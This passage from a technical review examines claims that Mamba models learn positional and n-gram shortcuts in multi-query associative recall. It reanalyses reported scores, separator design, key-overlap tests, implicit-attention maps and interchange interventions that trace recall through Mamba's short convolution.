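You et al. write that the shortcut does not weaken as models grow and may even become stronger. As an example, they say that the 13M model outperforms the 370M model on Last, but in their table the smaller model scores 17.48 and the larger 18.66. They may have meant the 130M model, which the 13.8M model does beat, though by only two points. They attribute the supposed worsening to overparameterisation, meaning more capacity than the task needs. Their scores show no such worsening, however, and from 130M upwards both moved-layout scores rise with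 each increase in model size.

However, the largest model has about a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest and scores only 3.7 points higher on Last and 5.9 points higher on Shuffle. Differences of that size could come from variation between training runs. Another appendix table reports 12.07 on Last and 14.31 on Shuffle for a small model that the paper calls "Tiny Mamba", without giving its size. If this is the 13.8M model again, two runs of the same model differ by more than the smallest and largest models do. The shortcut seems to be present at all four sizes, and scaling up seems to do little to remove it.

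The number of parameters may also be the wrong thing to compare. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) reports that Mamba gains more from wider layers than from extra ones. On a task that requires copying a whole string, a Mamba with 12 layers of width 1,024 scored 0%. Doubling the number of layers raised the score to 16%. Keeping 12 layers but widening them to reach the same total of 150 million parameters raised it to 100%.

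A lack of width seems unlikely to explain the larger models' results in the layout test. In Gu and Dao's standard configurations, the 370M and 1.4B models both have 48 layers, and the larger one is twice as wide. Going from 370M to 1.4B added less than three points on Last and about three on Shuffle. All four models score at least 98.94 on Standard, so they had learned their training task well. The training data still put every pair at the start, so training did not push the larger models toward a different rule.

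### The claim that Hyena and RWKV lack the shortcut

You et al. also ran the moved layouts on Hyena and RWKV, two other alternatives to attention. Hyena processes text with very long convolutions, and RWKV is a recurrent design related to attention. They conclude that neither has Mamba's positional shortcut, because neither shows a significant gap between familiar and unfamiliar layouts. They take this as a sign that the shortcut is closely tied to Mamba's selection mechanism.

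The scores do not support that conclusion. Hyena and RWKV both score below 5% when trained on Standard and tested on Last or Shuffle, but they also score below 5% when trained and tested on Shuffle. A model that has learned nothing useful about Shuffle cannot lose much accuracy when its training changes. With the floor at 5%, the denominator of $R$ is negative for both models, so the ratio is meaningless.

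The comparison also lacks its most important number, Hyena's score on Standard, which the paper does not report for the 153-million-parameter models used here. Without it, we can't tell whether a Standard-trained Hyena's accuracy drops on Last. If Hyena scored 70% on Standard and below 5% on Last, the gap would be more than 65 points, much like Mamba's. There is some reason to expect a respectable Standard score, because the same Hyena model scored 77.62 and RWKV scored 85.99 on a version of the task with two-token keys and values, apparently with the pairs at the start. That version marks each pair with special separator tokens, which may make it easier, so those scores can't replace the missing ones, but they do show that both models are capable of some form of recall.

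The failure on Shuffle may be a failure of training. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained Hyena, Mamba and attention models on MQAR at many learning rates. Attention did well across a wide range, while Hyena and Mamba stayed near zero at most rates and suddenly became nearly perfect at a few. This sensitivity can easily decide a comparison that tries only a handful of rates, and You and colleagues tried five. Mamba's high Standard score shows that at least one of the five worked for it, but there is no such evidence for Hyena on Shuffle. Width also matters. In Okpekpe and Orvieto's single-layer runs with 256 tokens and 16 pairs, the smallest Hyena that solved the task had a width of 1,024, compared with 64 for Mamba.

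*Constant-Memory Recall* (2026) treats a limit on a Transformer's stored context as a test of memory efficiency only if the Transformer learns recall without the limit. On its task with 32 pairs, chance was 3.1% and the threshold for having learned recall was 9.4%. Eleven Transformer configurations were run with three seeds each, and no run cleared the threshold, so under this rule the limited-memory test can't measure efficiency. The same rule would have prevented the conclusion about Hyena and RWKV. When the answer is moved, a drop in score, or the absence of one, is informative only if the model first scores well on its own training layout.

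A model that scores near the floor may still have stored useful information. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) examined the memories of 13 recurrent models that answered only about 3 to 14% of queries correctly. Given the model's own stored form of the right key, a simple linear fit recovered the value 52% of the time on unseen sequences, compared with about 5% when given the key of a different pair. The models therefore held many of the right associations but failed to use them. Hyena or RWKV could likewise be storing pairs by position even if its score is too low to show it.

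Even a proper Standard score with no drop on Last would not be enough to implicate Mamba's selection gate, because the three architectures differ in several parts at once. Boesch and Wee found that adding only a four-token convolution to a recurrent design raised its recall of 32 pairs from 0.518 to 0.983, although the gap narrowed a great deal once they tuned the learning rate for each version. Testing whether the gate is responsible would require changing only the gate and checking whether the positional drop goes away.

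In their limitations section, You and colleagues more cautiously call the results for other recurrent models preliminary and say that the question needs further validation. It is not yet known whether Hyena and RWKV take positional shortcuts. Finding out would require tuning each model until it does well on Standard, then moving the pairs.

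## Testing for an n-gram shortcut by changing keys and values

Moving the key-value pairs leaves the keys unchanged, so it cannot reveal whether a model recognises a key by only one of its tokens. Testing for this shortcut requires keys of more than one token. You et al. built three versions of MQAR, labelled by the number of tokens in each key and value. K1V1 is the ordinary test, K1V2 has two-token values, and K2V2 has two-token keys and values. They trained a separate Mamba-130M model on each version and tested every model on all three, and did the same with Pythia-160M as a control.

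### What the separators do

In K2V2, each pair has the form

$$\text{SEP}\quad k_0\quad k_1\quad \text{SEP}_{KV}\quad v_0\quad v_1\quad \text{SEP}.$$

SEP marks the start and end of the pair, and SEP_KV marks the border between key and value. Without these markers, the pair would appear as k0 k1 v0 v1, and the model could solve the task as a chain of ordinary lookups, using k1 as a one-token key for v0 and then v0 as a one-token key for v1. You and colleagues added the separators to prevent this, but they concede that a model may come to focus on the separators themselves.

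The separators only partly prevent the n-gram shortcut. The token just before v0 is now the same in every pair, so looking one token back no longer identifies the pair. But looking two tokens back still finds k1, which identifies the pair unless another key ends in the same token. And v1 still directly follows v0, so a model can find v1 from v0 without using the key.

Boesch and Wee use single-token answers because a model can predict the later tokens of a longer answer from the earlier ones when the evaluator feeds the correct earlier tokens back to it. In K2V2 the model gets credit only for the whole value, so it must still find v0 from the key. But the second value token adds little to the test of whether the model uses the key, so a replication should report the accuracy on v0 separately.

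The model can also use the separators as a template, because the rule "store whatever follows SEP_KV" is right for every pair in training. This can be tested by putting a SEP_KV and two random tokens in the padding, with no key before them, and counting how often those tokens appear as answers. Training also rewards the model for producing the closing SEP, so it learns the length of an answer as well as its content.

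### Which of the nine scores carry evidence

The scores are percentages.

| Tested on | Model | Trained on K1V1 | Trained on K1V2 | Trained on K2V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **K1V1** | Mamba | 99.95 | 99.81 | 66.82 |
| | Pythia | 99.95 | 94.67 | 66.54 |
| **K1V2** | Mamba | 0.00 | 99.96 | 96.66 |
| | Pythia | 0.00 | 99.97 | 85.20 |
| **K2V2** | Mamba | 0.00 | 99.90 | 99.98 |
| | Pythia | 0.00 | 1.21 | 100.00 |

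Both models learned every version they trained on. Pythia has the same zeros as Mamba in the K1V1 column, so the zeros don't show anything specific to Mamba, although You and colleagues cite them as a sign that it learns simple patterns. A model trained on one-token values has never had to produce a second token, so it would score zero for stopping too early even if it found the right pair every time and gave the right v0. The 2024 preprint by You and colleagues had no Pythia scores for these tests, which made the zeros easier to misread.

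Training on K2V2 and testing on K1V1 gives 66.82 for Mamba and 66.54 for Pythia. The drop is about the same for both architectures, so it is not evidence of a Mamba shortcut either.

The test on K1V2 after training on K2V2, which shortens the key from two tokens to one, does separate the models, with Mamba scoring 96.66 and Pythia 85.20. Mamba's smaller drop would be expected if it relied mostly on the last key token, which is still there. But a model that matches both tokens could also do well by treating the opening SEP as the first token of every key, since the keys would still differ in their last token.

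In the remaining case, the models are trained on K1V2 and tested on K2V2, so only the key length changes. Mamba scores 99.90 and Pythia 1.21. The paper's appendix discusses this result but gives the training setting as K1V1. Both models score 0.00 in that case in the paper's tables, so K1V1 must be an error for K1V2.

### Why the higher score can be the warning

Every key in K1V2 is one token long, so a model trained on it learns to identify the value by the token just before SEP_KV. If it applies that rule to K2V2, it uses only the second key token, k1, and ignores the first, k0. This works almost every time, because the keys consist of random tokens and two keys rarely have the same last token.

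How rarely depends on the number of possible key tokens. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which half the vocabulary serves as keys and the other half as values. With a vocabulary of 20,000, that gives 10,000 key tokens. In a list of 32 pairs, the chance that a given key shares its last token with another is about 31 in 10,000, or 0.3%. A model that reads only the last token would then have to guess between two values and would be right half the time. Its expected score is

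$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.0031 \approx 99.85\%,$$

and with eight pairs it would be about 99.97%. Mamba's 99.90 after training on K1V2 is in this range, and so is its 99.98 after training on K2V2 itself. Ordinary K2V2 therefore cannot show that a model uses the whole key, even when the model trained on two-token keys.

The score of 99.90 doesn't prove that the model uses a last-token rule. In K1V2, the token two places before SEP_KV is always the opening SEP, so training doesn't teach the model to ignore that place. In the K2V2 test, that place holds k0 in both the stored pair and the query. A model that compared all the tokens near SEP_KV would find a match there and would also score almost 100%.

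Pythia's 1.21% should not count as a pass. Its training did no more than Mamba's to encourage combining two key tokens, so its failure does not show that it was combining them. The score is also worse than guessing. With the separators, each pair takes at least six tokens, so at most about 42 pairs and their queries fit into 512 tokens. Picking one of 42 stored values at random would score 2.4%, and guessing would be more accurate with fewer pairs. The longer key seems to disrupt Pythia's answers altogether.

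The contrast supports the claim that a model can solve K2V2 without having learned what a two-token key is. This claim is narrower than the view You et al. take it to support, that Mamba succeeds through structural cues instead of true n-gram recall. Determining how Mamba solves K2V2 requires testing it on different keys that end in the same token.

### Keys that end in the same token

The K2V2 robustness test of You and colleagues uses keys that share their last token and differ in the first, like "red fox" and "grey fox". The models were trained on the ordinary K2V2 task. Mamba's score drops from 99.98 to 66.01, while Pythia is unaffected, scoring 99.99.

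The paper's main text and appendix describe the test differently. In the main text, all the keys in a sequence end in the same token. In the appendix, each original key gets one noisy copy with the same last token and a new first token, so only two keys share each ending. The calculation here assumes the main text's version, with every pair queried once.

If a model reads only the last token and $m$ pairs share it, the query fits all $m$ pairs equally well, so the model answers $1/m$ of the queries correctly. Guessing at random and always choosing the latest value give the same accuracy, since each value is the right answer to exactly one query. A model that chose v0 and v1 separately could mix tokens from different values and would score only $1/m^2$.

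| Pairs sharing the last token | Model picks one whole value | Model picks each value token separately |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 6.25% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1.6% |

Mamba scored above 90% with four pairs, far more than the 25% of a last-token reader. If it uses the whole key on a share $w$ of the queries and otherwise guesses among the $m$ values, its score is

$$S = w + \frac{1-w}{m}.$$

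With $S = 0.9$ and $m = 4$, $w$ is 0.87. Under the appendix's version, $m$ is 2 and $w$ is 0.8. In both cases, Mamba must have used the first key token on most queries when the list was short. A strict last-token rule cannot explain that, even though ordinary K2V2 would have rewarded such a rule.

The accuracy then falls sharply as the number of pairs grows. The paper plots it for lists of 1 to 32 pairs but does not say which of these lengths go into the 66.01, so that average can't be compared with a single floor. Under the appendix's version, the last-token floor would be 50% for every length if the order of the original and noisy pairs is random. If the test queried only the originals, a model that took the latest match would score zero when the noisy pairs always came last, and 100%, without reading k0, when they always came first. A new version of the test should therefore mix the order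 and query both members of each couple.

### Confusion between similar keys

You et al. conclude that Mamba relies on frequent fragments of the keys and fails when noise overwhelms them. But a model that uses both tokens can also confuse keys that are partly alike, because a recurrent state stores them on top of each other.

A simple model shows how. Let each key be the sum of two vectors, one for each token, and let vectors for different tokens be at right angles and have length 1. A query then matches its own key with strength 2, and it matches a key that shares only the last token with strength 1. When all the keys share their last token, the layer reads out

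$$2\,v_{\text{right}} + \sum_{\text{others}} v.$$

The right value is still the strongest single item in the sum. If the values from three other pairs point in random directions, they add up to a vector of length about 1.7. With 31 other pairs, the length is about 5.6, and a state with few dimensions may no longer keep the right value distinct. Accuracy would be high for short lists and fall for long ones, as it does for Mamba, even though this model gives both key tokens equal weight.

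*Sparse Delta Memory* (2026) found a large effect of this kind in another recurrent design. With 200 pairs and a fixed state size, changing only the type of key raised accuracy from 3% for UUIDs, which are long random identifiers, to 30% for single letters. The paper attributes the gap to similar keys colliding in memory. Models with more memory did better on every type of key.

Two other models without attention, Hyena and RWKV, also lose accuracy on the shared-token test. Compared with ordinary K2V2, Hyena drops by about 12 points to 65.92, and RWKV by about 13 points to 72.62. Mamba loses more, keeping 66% of its ordinary score while the other two keep about 85%. You et al. stress that Mamba starts well ahead of both and ends up level with them, and they see this as a sign of its n-gram shortcut. But some of Mamba's loss may come from a weakness that all three models share.

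Rerunning the test with keys that share their first token and differ in the last would be a very useful control. A model that reads only the last token would lose no performance, whereas the simple model above would lose as much as before. The paper reports no such test, and its noise always leaves the last token in place.

It would also help to keep the number of pairs constant at, say, 16 and vary only how many share an ending. The amount to remember then stays the same while the number of confusable keys goes from 1 to 16. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, used a related control in models that combine recurrent or sliding-window layers with full attention. Recall fell when they added records that fit the query but had a different answer. It did not fall when they lengthened the prompt with records of another category and kept the number of conflicting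 records constant.

The comparison is missing two Mamba models. One, trained on shared-token keys, would show how much of the loss remains when the first token matters during training. Its score is also needed as the home score for the ratio $R$, used earlier for moved layouts. The other is the model trained on K1V2. If it scored about 25% with four shared endings, its 99.90 on ordinary K2V2 would almost certainly come from reading the last token alone.

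### Tests that require the whole key

Even when keys are long, a model can sometimes pass a test by matching only part of each key. *Tasklets* (2026), a set of small tests for comparing architectures, includes a "fuzzy recall" task in which keys and values can each have one or more tokens. One worked example has the keys (6), (2), (7, 3) and (5, 1, 4), and another has (9, 2) and (3, 6). No two keys in the same example end in the same token, so the last token alone would identify each key. The test is stricter when randomly generated keys happen to share a last token, but the score then depends on how often that occurs.

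*Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) directly controls how much the keys overlap. For example, a two-token key can reappear as the first two tokens of a three-token key. The model must match a query from its first token and recognise where the key ends. At the hardest of three levels, small versions of Mamba 1, 2 and 3 all did worse than Rochau's own designs. This shows that confusable keys are still a problem for the newest Mamba, but the comparison does not isolate the cause. Overlap could hurt performance through interference as well as through a shortcut.

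Another approach is to make the correct value depend on both the key and its context. In the joint recall task of *Overcoming Long-Context Limitations of State-Space Models via Context-Dependent Sparse Attention* (2025), the same key has different values in different contexts. In the paper's example, the answer "math" requires combining "Alice" with both "Monday" and "morning". If the list also gives Alice other subjects at other times, a model that reads only her name cannot tell which one is correct. To make full use of this design, a test should include separate baseline scores for models that read only the key and models that read only the context.

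### How much the four-token window explains

Mamba scores below 5% on K4V8, a version with four-token keys and eight-token values. You et al. argue that the short convolution's four-token window is too short for this version. Their global gate raises the score to 80.54%. The table shows what the window covers in the lowest layer when it reaches each value token.

| Window ends at | Window in K2V2 | Key tokens covered | Window in K4V8 | Key tokens covered |
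|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | k0 k1 SEP_KV v0 | 2 of 2 | k2 k3 SEP_KV v0 | 2 of 4 |
| v1 | k1 SEP_KV v0 v1 | 1 of 2 | k3 SEP_KV v0 v1 | 1 of 4 |
| v2 | – | – | SEP_KV v0 v1 v2 | 0 of 4 |
| v3 | – | – | v0 v1 v2 v3 | 0 of 4 |

At v0, the lowest layer can tie the value to the whole key in K2V2, but only to the second half of the key in K4V8. This makes an n-gram shortcut easy to learn, since the end of the key is within that layer's window when it processes v0. In the shared-token test, k0 is the only useful key token, and it is at the far edge of the window.

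Missing half the key does not explain a score below 5%, however, because the last two tokens of a random four-token key almost always identify it. In the one K4V8 example the paper prints, Mamba gets the first four value tokens right and the last four wrong, so it evidently found the right pair but failed to complete the value. By v2 the window no longer contains any key tokens, yet v2 and v3 are both right, so the errors do not begin at the edge of the window.

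You et al. tried filters of 8, 16 and 32 tokens and report that widening alone was not enough for K4V8 either. A 16-token filter that ends at the last value token covers the whole pair, which takes 13 tokens from k0 to v7. They ran K4V8 only in the Shuffle layout, where Mamba reaches just 81% even with single-token keys and values. The low K4V8 score could therefore reflect the scattered pairs and the amount to remember, as well as the length of the key.

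Stacked layers also extend the reach. If each layer can bring information forward by $W-1$ tokens, then $L$ layers can bring it forward by

$$L(W-1).$$

Two layers with four-token filters reach six tokens back. In K4V8, k0 is only five tokens before v0, so the second layer can link v0 to the complete key. Cheng and colleagues tested this limit with sliding-window attention, where each layer could look back only a fixed number of tokens. With three layers and a window of two, changing a word three places before the value had an effect, but changing one four places before it had exactly zero effect within those layers. Models with recurrent layers showed effects from further back, which is consistent with the state carrying information beyond any window.

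Training cannot overcome the limit where it applies. If the only token that distinguishes two keys is out of reach, swapping that token between the keys does not change what the model stores about their values. The model therefore gives the same answer before and after the swap, and at most one of them can be correct. Mamba has no such hard limit, so the short convolution may favour an n-gram shortcut but does not force the model to use one.

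### What theory says about n-gram rules

An n-gram language model predicts the next word from the last $n-1$ words alone. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2025) prove in *State space models can express n-gram languages* that a one-layer state space model can reproduce any n-gram model as closely as desired. The state space model needs one hidden neuron per rule, where a rule gives the probabilities of the next word after a particular run of $n-1$ words. For example, a rule might give "upset", "angry", "elated" and "excited" a probability of one quarter each after "and was too". The model's size depends on the number of rules, not the number of sentences they can produce.

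Their proof also shows how a recurrent state can act as a short window. With fixed matrices $A$ and $B$, the state at step $T$ is

$$h_T = Bx_T + ABx_{T-1} + A^2Bx_{T-2} + \dots$$

If $A^n = 0$, every term from $A^n$ onwards vanishes, and the state depends only on the last $n$ tokens.

In a small experiment, a model with 145 hidden neurons was trained on English sentences generated from 145 rules of this kind, each based on three words. After training on only 40 sentences, it completed unseen ones almost perfectly. The trained matrix did not exactly match the kind in the proof, but nearly all its eigenvalues had magnitude below 1, so old inputs faded. Hidden states that followed the same three words clustered together.

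The theorem shows that state space models can represent n-gram rules, but it doesn't show that training leads them to use these rules instead of retrieval. It covers a simpler model than Mamba, with no selection gate. Mamba's decay factors are always above zero, so its state can approximate a strict window of recent tokens but never match one exactly.

The rules in the theorem are also fixed after training, whereas in MQAR the value paired with a key changes between sequences. An n-gram shortcut in MQAR is a fixed rule about which part of the key to look up. Nandakumar and colleagues note that transformers can represent n-gram models too, so this ability cannot explain why Mamba and Pythia differ on the shared-token test.

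## Looking inside the model to see how it finds the answer

Changing the input shows what a model's answer depends on, but not which computation produces it. Mamba's errors on keys that share a last token, for example, could come from ignoring part of the key or from mixing up similar keys. Researchers have two main ways to examine the computation directly. They can calculate how much weight a layer gives each earlier token, or they can replace activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes) and see whether the answer changes.

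### The recurrence as a table of weights

An attention layer computes a table of weights, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can draw on. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed that a Mamba layer implies a similar table, although it never computes one. To find it, start from an empty state and apply the update three times:

$$h_1 = \bar{B}_1 x_1$$

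$$h_2 = \bar{A}_2 \bar{B}_1 x_1 + \bar{B}_2 x_2$$

$$h_3 = \bar{A}_3 \bar{A}_2 \bar{B}_1 x_1 + \bar{A}_3 \bar{B}_2 x_2 + \bar{B}_3 x_3$$

Multiplying the last line by $C_3$ gives the output $y_3$, and the number in front of each $x_j$ is the weight of token $j$. In general, it is the product from the earlier formula for a token's contribution:

$$\alpha_{ij} = C_i \left( \prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \bar{A}_k \right) \bar{B}_j .$$

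For example, suppose the state is a single number, with $A = -1$ and $B_t = C_t = 1$ at every token, and the selection gate is 1 at the first of three tokens and 0.1 at the other two. The layer then writes the tokens with strengths 1, 0.1 and 0.1, and each of the last two steps keeps $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, of the old state.

| | Weight of token 1 | Weight of token 2 | Weight of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
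| Output 1 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Output 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | – |
| Output 3 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

If the tokens have the values 7, 4 and 0, the last row gives 0.82 × 7 + 0.09 × 4, which is about 6.09 with unrounded weights. The recurrence gives the same result, with states of 7, 6.73 and 6.09. If the gate opens at token 2 instead of token 1, the last row becomes 0.03, 0.90 and 0.10.

A token with a large weight can still contribute little to the output, because the layer multiplies the weight by the token's value. If token 1 has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1, it contributes 0.08, while token 2, with a weight of 0.09 and a value of 40, contributes 3.6.

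The weights also differ from attention weights in that they can be negative and a row need not add up to 1. Ali and colleagues explain that each channel of a layer (one of the parallel streams of numbers it processes) has its own table of weights. Mamba-130M has 1,536 channels in each of its 24 layers, so a single input produces 36,864 tables.

### What the weights in layer 22 show

You et al. plotted these weights for a Mamba-130M trained on the Standard layout. On 64-token Standard sequences, layer 22's largest weights were on the key-value pairs, and they stayed there when the number of pairs varied from 4 to 16 and the length from 64 to 256 tokens. But when the pairs moved, as in the Last and Shuffle layouts, the largest weights remained at the start of the sequence, which now held mostly padding.

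A positional shortcut would produce this pattern, which also fits the model's low scores on those layouts. The activation at any position contains information only from that token and earlier ones, so if a layer draws only on positions before the first pair, its state cannot supply the value. A heat map shows where the largest weights are, but smaller weights on the real pairs could still matter.

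The choice of layer also weakens the evidence. In many layers, the weights lie close to the diagonal, meaning that each token draws mainly on its recent neighbours. You and colleagues focused on layer 22 because its weights were clearly on the pairs in the Standard layout. They plotted all the layers for one Standard setting, but only layer 22 for the moved layouts, so the weights in another layer may have moved with the pairs. They also don't show the same maps for a model trained on Shuffle, which would reveal whether a more successful model looks different. They don't explain how they combined the layer's 1,536 tables into one picture. If they averaged them, positive and negative weights could have cancelled out.

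Instead of a heat map, a replication could report the share of each query's total absolute weight that falls on the real pair positions. In a 64-token Last sequence with eight pairs, the pairs are at positions 17 to 32. For a query at position 48, evenly spread weights would put 33% of the total on those positions and 33% on positions 1 to 16, where the pairs used to be, so a strong preference for either location would be easy to see. Reporting both shares for every layer would avoid having to choose a single layer.

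### What the table leaves out

The table covers only the state update. A Mamba block also contains the short convolution, an activation function and a separate gate on the output. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, include these parts in a fuller table,

$$H = W' \alpha Z M .$$

From right to left, $M$ is the short convolution, $Z$ is the activation function, $\alpha$ is the table above and $W'$ is the output gate. They report that maps made from $H$ worked better than the simpler ones in tests on images and text, but they note that attention is not in itself an explanation.

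The convolution alone can change what a map means. Suppose the filter in the three-token example passes on only the previous token. Position 1 has no previous token, so the large weight of 0.82 multiplies zero, and the bright column in the map contributes nothing to the last output. Token 1 reaches the state at position 2, so its true weight in the last output is 0.09.

The state table can even leave out the whole mechanism, as Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*. They trained small Mamba models on sequences in which a number stands next to two "anchor" tokens, each representing a simple function that the model must apply to the number. The state gave little weight to any of these three tokens, and setting those weights to zero hardly changed the answers. Replacing the convolution's output with the output from a sequence with different anchors changed nearly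 all the answers to match those anchors. The convolution had therefore carried the information, almost none of which would have appeared in a map of $\alpha$.

The tokens in that task are neighbours, so a convolution can solve it easily. In MQAR, the query is usually much further from its pair. But four-token filters stacked over 24 layers can reach 72 tokens back, further than the length of the 64-token sequences in which You and colleagues moved the pairs. So even there, information could reach the query through the convolutions instead of the recurrent state. Setting layer 22's weights on the first tokens to zero would show whether the model's answers depend on them. The paper does not report this test.

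### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention replaces one activation with the same activation from another input. If the answer changes, the answer depends on that activation. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that researchers often prefer this to setting an activation to zero or to an average, because those replacements can produce internal states that the model never reaches on real inputs. The model may fail for that reason alone.

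Arora and colleagues use the method to follow the key through the model. With the animals from the earlier example, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on "fox 7 owl 4" with the query "owl", and save its activations.
2. Change the key in the list, so that the model reads "fox 7 cat 4" with the query "owl". It can no longer find the answer by matching.
3. Run the changed input again, but put back one saved activation. Record how much of the probability of the right answer, 4, returns.

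Their models have two layers, and they restore the input to the second layer at one position at a time. The interpretation depends on which restored position brings back the answer.

| Position restored | What it means if the answer returns |
|---|---|
| Value (4) | The first layer tied the key to the value, and the second looks up that tie |
| Query (final "owl") | The first layer has already found the answer |
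| Key ("owl" in the list) | The second layer still has to make the tie and look it up |

Recovery at the value is the usual sign of induction, in which the model first links the key to its value and later looks up that link.

The scores are easier to compare as a share of what the corruption removed:

$$\frac{L_{\text{restored}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

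where $L$ is the probability of the right answer. The share is meaningful only if the clean model does well. H3, an older state space model, gave the right answer a probability of 1.0% before the corruption and 0.6% after it, so there was almost nothing to restore.

### Where each architecture recovers the answer

Arora and colleagues trained each architecture on about 100,000 sequences with 32 pairs, a vocabulary of 8,192 and a single query. They tried five model widths and a range of learning rates. Besides attention and Mamba, the comparison included Based, which alternates short convolutions with a form of attention that needs less compute, and DeltaNet, another recurrent design. The table gives the average probability of the right answer at width 256, in percent.

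| | Clean | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

The Based model reached its best score, 98.9%, at width 128. Corrupting the key lowered every model's score to near or below the 3.1% expected from guessing among the 32 values.

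Attention and Based recover fully at the value position and not at all at the query position. Mamba shows the opposite pattern, so the answer is already at the query position when its second layer starts, which Arora and colleagues call direct retrieval. One Mamba model, with width 32, recovered at the key position instead (70.9% of a possible 74.4%), so its second layer retrieved the answer.

One-layer models confirm the difference. Mamba's accuracy was 96.25% with one layer and 91.25% with two, while one-layer attention failed. But recovery at the query shows only that the first layer was enough, not how it found the answer. A layer that matches keys would look the same in this test as one that uses some other rule.

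### The convolution ties the pair together

Arora and colleagues restored the output of the short convolution inside each layer, before it enters the state. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, restoring the first layer's convolution output at the *next key*, the token just after the value, brought back the answer. In the tenth, a model of width 32, restoring the second layer's convolution output at the value did so.

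In "fox 7 owl 4", the four-token window at "owl" contains both "fox" and "7", so the layer can write the first pair into its state while it processes the second key. At the query, the layer reads the value from its state. Arora and colleagues count this as induction because the model associates the key with the value and later looks up that association, although both steps happen in a single layer.

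In the earlier experiment with filter widths, Mamba failed to learn this task at width 1 but succeeded at width 2, so it needs some mixing of neighbouring tokens. The result also suggests that the model can connect a key to its value somewhere other than at the next key. At width 2, the window at "owl" contains only "7" and "owl", so the filter cannot connect "fox" to "7" there. A model with that filter most likely connects them at the value, where the window contains "fox" and "7". The published interventions on the convolution's output do not cover these narrower filters.

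You et al. also found that Mamba without the convolution failed in all their synthetic settings. Retraining without a component shows whether a model needs it to learn the task, while an interchange intervention shows whether a trained model uses it. For associative recall, the two results agree.

The convolution's short reach does not seem to be the main cause of the positional shortcut. When You and colleagues widened the filter from 4 to 32 tokens in a small Standard-trained Mamba, the model scored only 24.70% on Last and 29.48% on Shuffle. Their small models with the usual filter scored between 12% and 21% on these layouts, so the wider filter helped somewhat, but most of the drop in accuracy remained.

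Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, found that Mamba-130M, which was trained on ordinary text, also often writes a token's information into the state at the next position. They traced this "Off-by-One motif" to the convolution and did not see it in a Transformer of similar size.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the same shift in a 370-million-parameter Mamba. In one of their test texts, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, and Lauren and Isaac then give a necklace to someone. The next word should be "Lucas". Plots of the state in layer 39 showed strong lines one token after each name. They warned against relying on these plots because the plots are not causal evidence. Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution might have moved the names. The convolution has four parts, one for each position in its window, and they replaced each part separately. The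 part that reads the previous token had the effect, which pointed to layer 39's convolution. They left open why the model shifts names.

In the heat maps of layer 22, the weight for a pair may therefore appear one column too far to the right. But a one-column error cannot explain weights that stay at the start when the pairs have moved 16 positions away.

The next-key finding may also explain why Mamba has trouble with scattered pairs. In an unbroken list, every value except the last comes just before another key, so a model can learn to store a pair when it reads the next key. In Shuffle, padding often follows the value, so such a model would fail to store the pair. This could help explain why the Last-trained model did so much worse on Shuffle than the Shuffle-trained one. To check this, one could group the errors on Shuffle by whether a key or padding follows the value.

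### A filter with a fixed order

The convolution multiplies each place in its window by a different learned number, so its output depends on the order of the tokens. For the tokens $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4$, it computes

$$c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + c_3 v_3 + c_4 v_4 + \beta ,$$

with a fixed bias $\beta$. The same tokens in reverse give a different sum unless the four multipliers happen to be equal. A model needs some sensitivity to order, since "fox 7" and "7 fox" can mean different things. But Chen and colleagues argue that it makes symmetric patterns hard for Mamba to learn.

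The test uses sets of three numbers. Each sequence contains five of the six possible orderings of a set, followed by a query that reverses one of those five. The model must identify which one was reversed. Unrelated numbers separate the query from the five orderings by more than the combined reach of the convolutions, which is six tokens in a two-layer model. Mamba reached 100% accuracy on its training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones, even when they used numbers seen in training. A Transformer solved the task.

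This failure is ordinary overfitting, not a shortcut, because the model failed even on new examples of the kind it was trained on. The result shows that the convolution can keep Mamba from learning a rule as well as help it learn one.

Mamba also solved the task once Chen and colleagues gave the state update direct access to the tokens, bypassing the convolution, and added an explicit code for each position. They take this to confirm that the convolution was the problem. But the fix involved two changes, and position codes alone were enough to move one Mamba model to the symmetric solution in the anchor task. A cleaner test was to set all the convolution's multipliers to 1, which removes information about token order. The model then favoured the symmetric solution to the anchor task, as their explanation predicts. They used small models and synthetic data, and note that larger models may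 behave differently.

### When the value is not next to the key

In associative recall, the value always comes right after its key, so a convolution can link them by relative position alone, without identifying which tokens belong together. Arora and colleagues designed Associative Treecall to remove this regularity. Their example from ordinary language is "John had chicken and Mary had pork", followed by "The chicken was eaten by". The model must connect "chicken" to "John", and should still do so when the two words are further apart, as in "John decided to have chicken".

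Treecall generates its sequences from a random grammar. Each rule produces a group of symbols, and the last symbol in the group is the "parent" of the others. Groups can contain other groups. In the string "p r q a", "p r" could be a group inside a larger one that ends in "a". The parent of "p" is then "r", one place to the right, and the parent of "r" is "a", two places to the right. The query names a symbol, and the model must give its parent. If a symbol occurs more than once, the query refers to its last occurrence.

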